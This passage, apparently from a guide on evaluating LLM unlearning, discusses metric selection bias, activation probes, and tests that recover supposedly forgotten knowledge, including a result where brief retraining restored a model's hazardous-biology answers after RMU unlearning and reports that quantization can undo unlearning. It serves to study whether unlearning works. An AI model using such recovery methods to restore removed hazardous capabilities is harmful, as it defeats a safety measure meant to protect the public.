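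In a test for memorized text, the gap between metrics is easier to interpret. If the rate of exact copies falls to zero during training while the rate of copies within five edits barely changes, the model has learned to vary the wording. If both rates fall, the model may still be reproducing the text in a form that neither metric detects. For example, ROUGE-L and edit distance both miss a full paraphrase, so keeping one of them out of training does little to catch paraphrases that the other misses.

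*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) found the same problem with related metrics. It follows the usual advice by using one metric, COMET, only to select translations and reporting several others. Selecting by COMET also raised scores on several other neural metrics, but these have similar designs and training data, so they probably share some of its errors. One of them, XCOMET, is from the same family as COMET. The human ratings that the study collected for English to Japanese are therefore stronger evidence.

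A held-out metric also becomes less reliable once developers use it to choose between models. If they train 20 equally good versions and the metric has a standard error of one point, the top-scoring version will on average score about 1.9 points too high by chance. Repeated selection also favors versions that benefit from the metric's blind spots. In the COMET experiment, choosing among 20 candidates distorted the scores even though the model's weights never changed.

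Unlearning research has this weakness too. Singh and colleagues trained and tested on different paraphrases, but they used the worst-case score to compare learning rates and loss weights, so some reported results may look slightly better than they should. Choi and colleagues avoided this by choosing all settings on the original questions before running the paraphrased ones. Once developers use a final test to fix the problems it finds, the test is no longer unseen and they need to write another.

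### Probing the model's activations

All these checks depend on what the model writes. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier, often a linear one, trained to predict a property from the model's internal activations. Yüce and colleagues cite research in which probes recovered word classes and grammatical relations from the activations of language models. A tester could similarly train a probe to separate true from false statements about a topic the model has supposedly forgotten.

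A probe can learn the answers to its training statements itself. A linear probe on activations with 3,000 dimensions can almost always fit any yes-or-no labels for 100 statements perfectly, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new statements counts. If it succeeds on those, the activations contain information related to the answer, though the probe may be relying on clues in the wording. Training the same kind of probe on a retain-only model shows how much accuracy is possible without the forgotten data. A probe's success doesn't establish that the model uses the information or could be made to say it.

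A failed probe establishes less than a successful one, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that the classifier can't use. For example, the debiased word vectors looked neutral along the gender direction, but a classifier that used the whole vector could still detect gender information.

### What further training can establish

Training an unlearned model a little further tests whether supposedly forgotten knowledge comes back easily. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such result from Łucki and colleagues. After unlearning with RMU, a model correctly answered 29.9% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After training on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, nearly matching its 64.4% before unlearning. The gain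 amounts to about 400 questions, far more than the model could plausibly have learned to answer from five examples on other subjects.

Feng and colleagues object, however, that such training can create the knowledge it seems to uncover. They took Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have had hidden knowledge of it, and trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on other questions from the set. They attribute this to patterns that the questions share. The set has ten questions per author, so if the same author appeared in both the training and test questions, some of the gain may also come from facts about that author. The model may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. In an unlearned model, any of these effects would look like recovered knowledge.

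Giving the same further training to an unlearned model and a model that never saw the data shows how much of the unlearned model's gain comes from the training itself. If the unlearned model's score rises from 30% to 62% and the comparison model's from 30% to 40%, only 22 of the 32 points are evidence of surviving knowledge. For facts learned in pretraining, there is usually no such comparison model, so the best substitute is to train on very few examples that are unrelated to the answers.

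Another check is quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer digits. It uses no training data, so it can't teach the model any facts. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding brought back knowledge that several unlearning methods had apparently removed. With their own method, JensUn, none of the removed knowledge came back at 8-bit or 4-bit precision.

The answer format can also change the result. Feng and colleagues scored the same biology questions by which letter the model found most probable and by which answer text it found most probable. Further training restored the original accuracy when they compared letters but not when they compared texts, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Someone who tested only one format would have been wrong about the other. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats, along with an estimate of how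 much information the test itself added to the model.

If retraining recovers little of the knowledge, the knowledge may be gone, or the tester may have used the wrong examples, too few steps or the wrong format. To make this test hard to pass, Singh and colleagues had a model forget 20 facts about the Salem witch trials and then trained it on ten of them. It recovered only one of the other ten. This is fairly good evidence that relearning some of the facts doesn't restore the rest, but it doesn't rule out that different training would.

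Probing or retraining a model requires access to its weights, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't give to outsiders. Outside testers of those models have to rely on varied questions and a well-validated judge.
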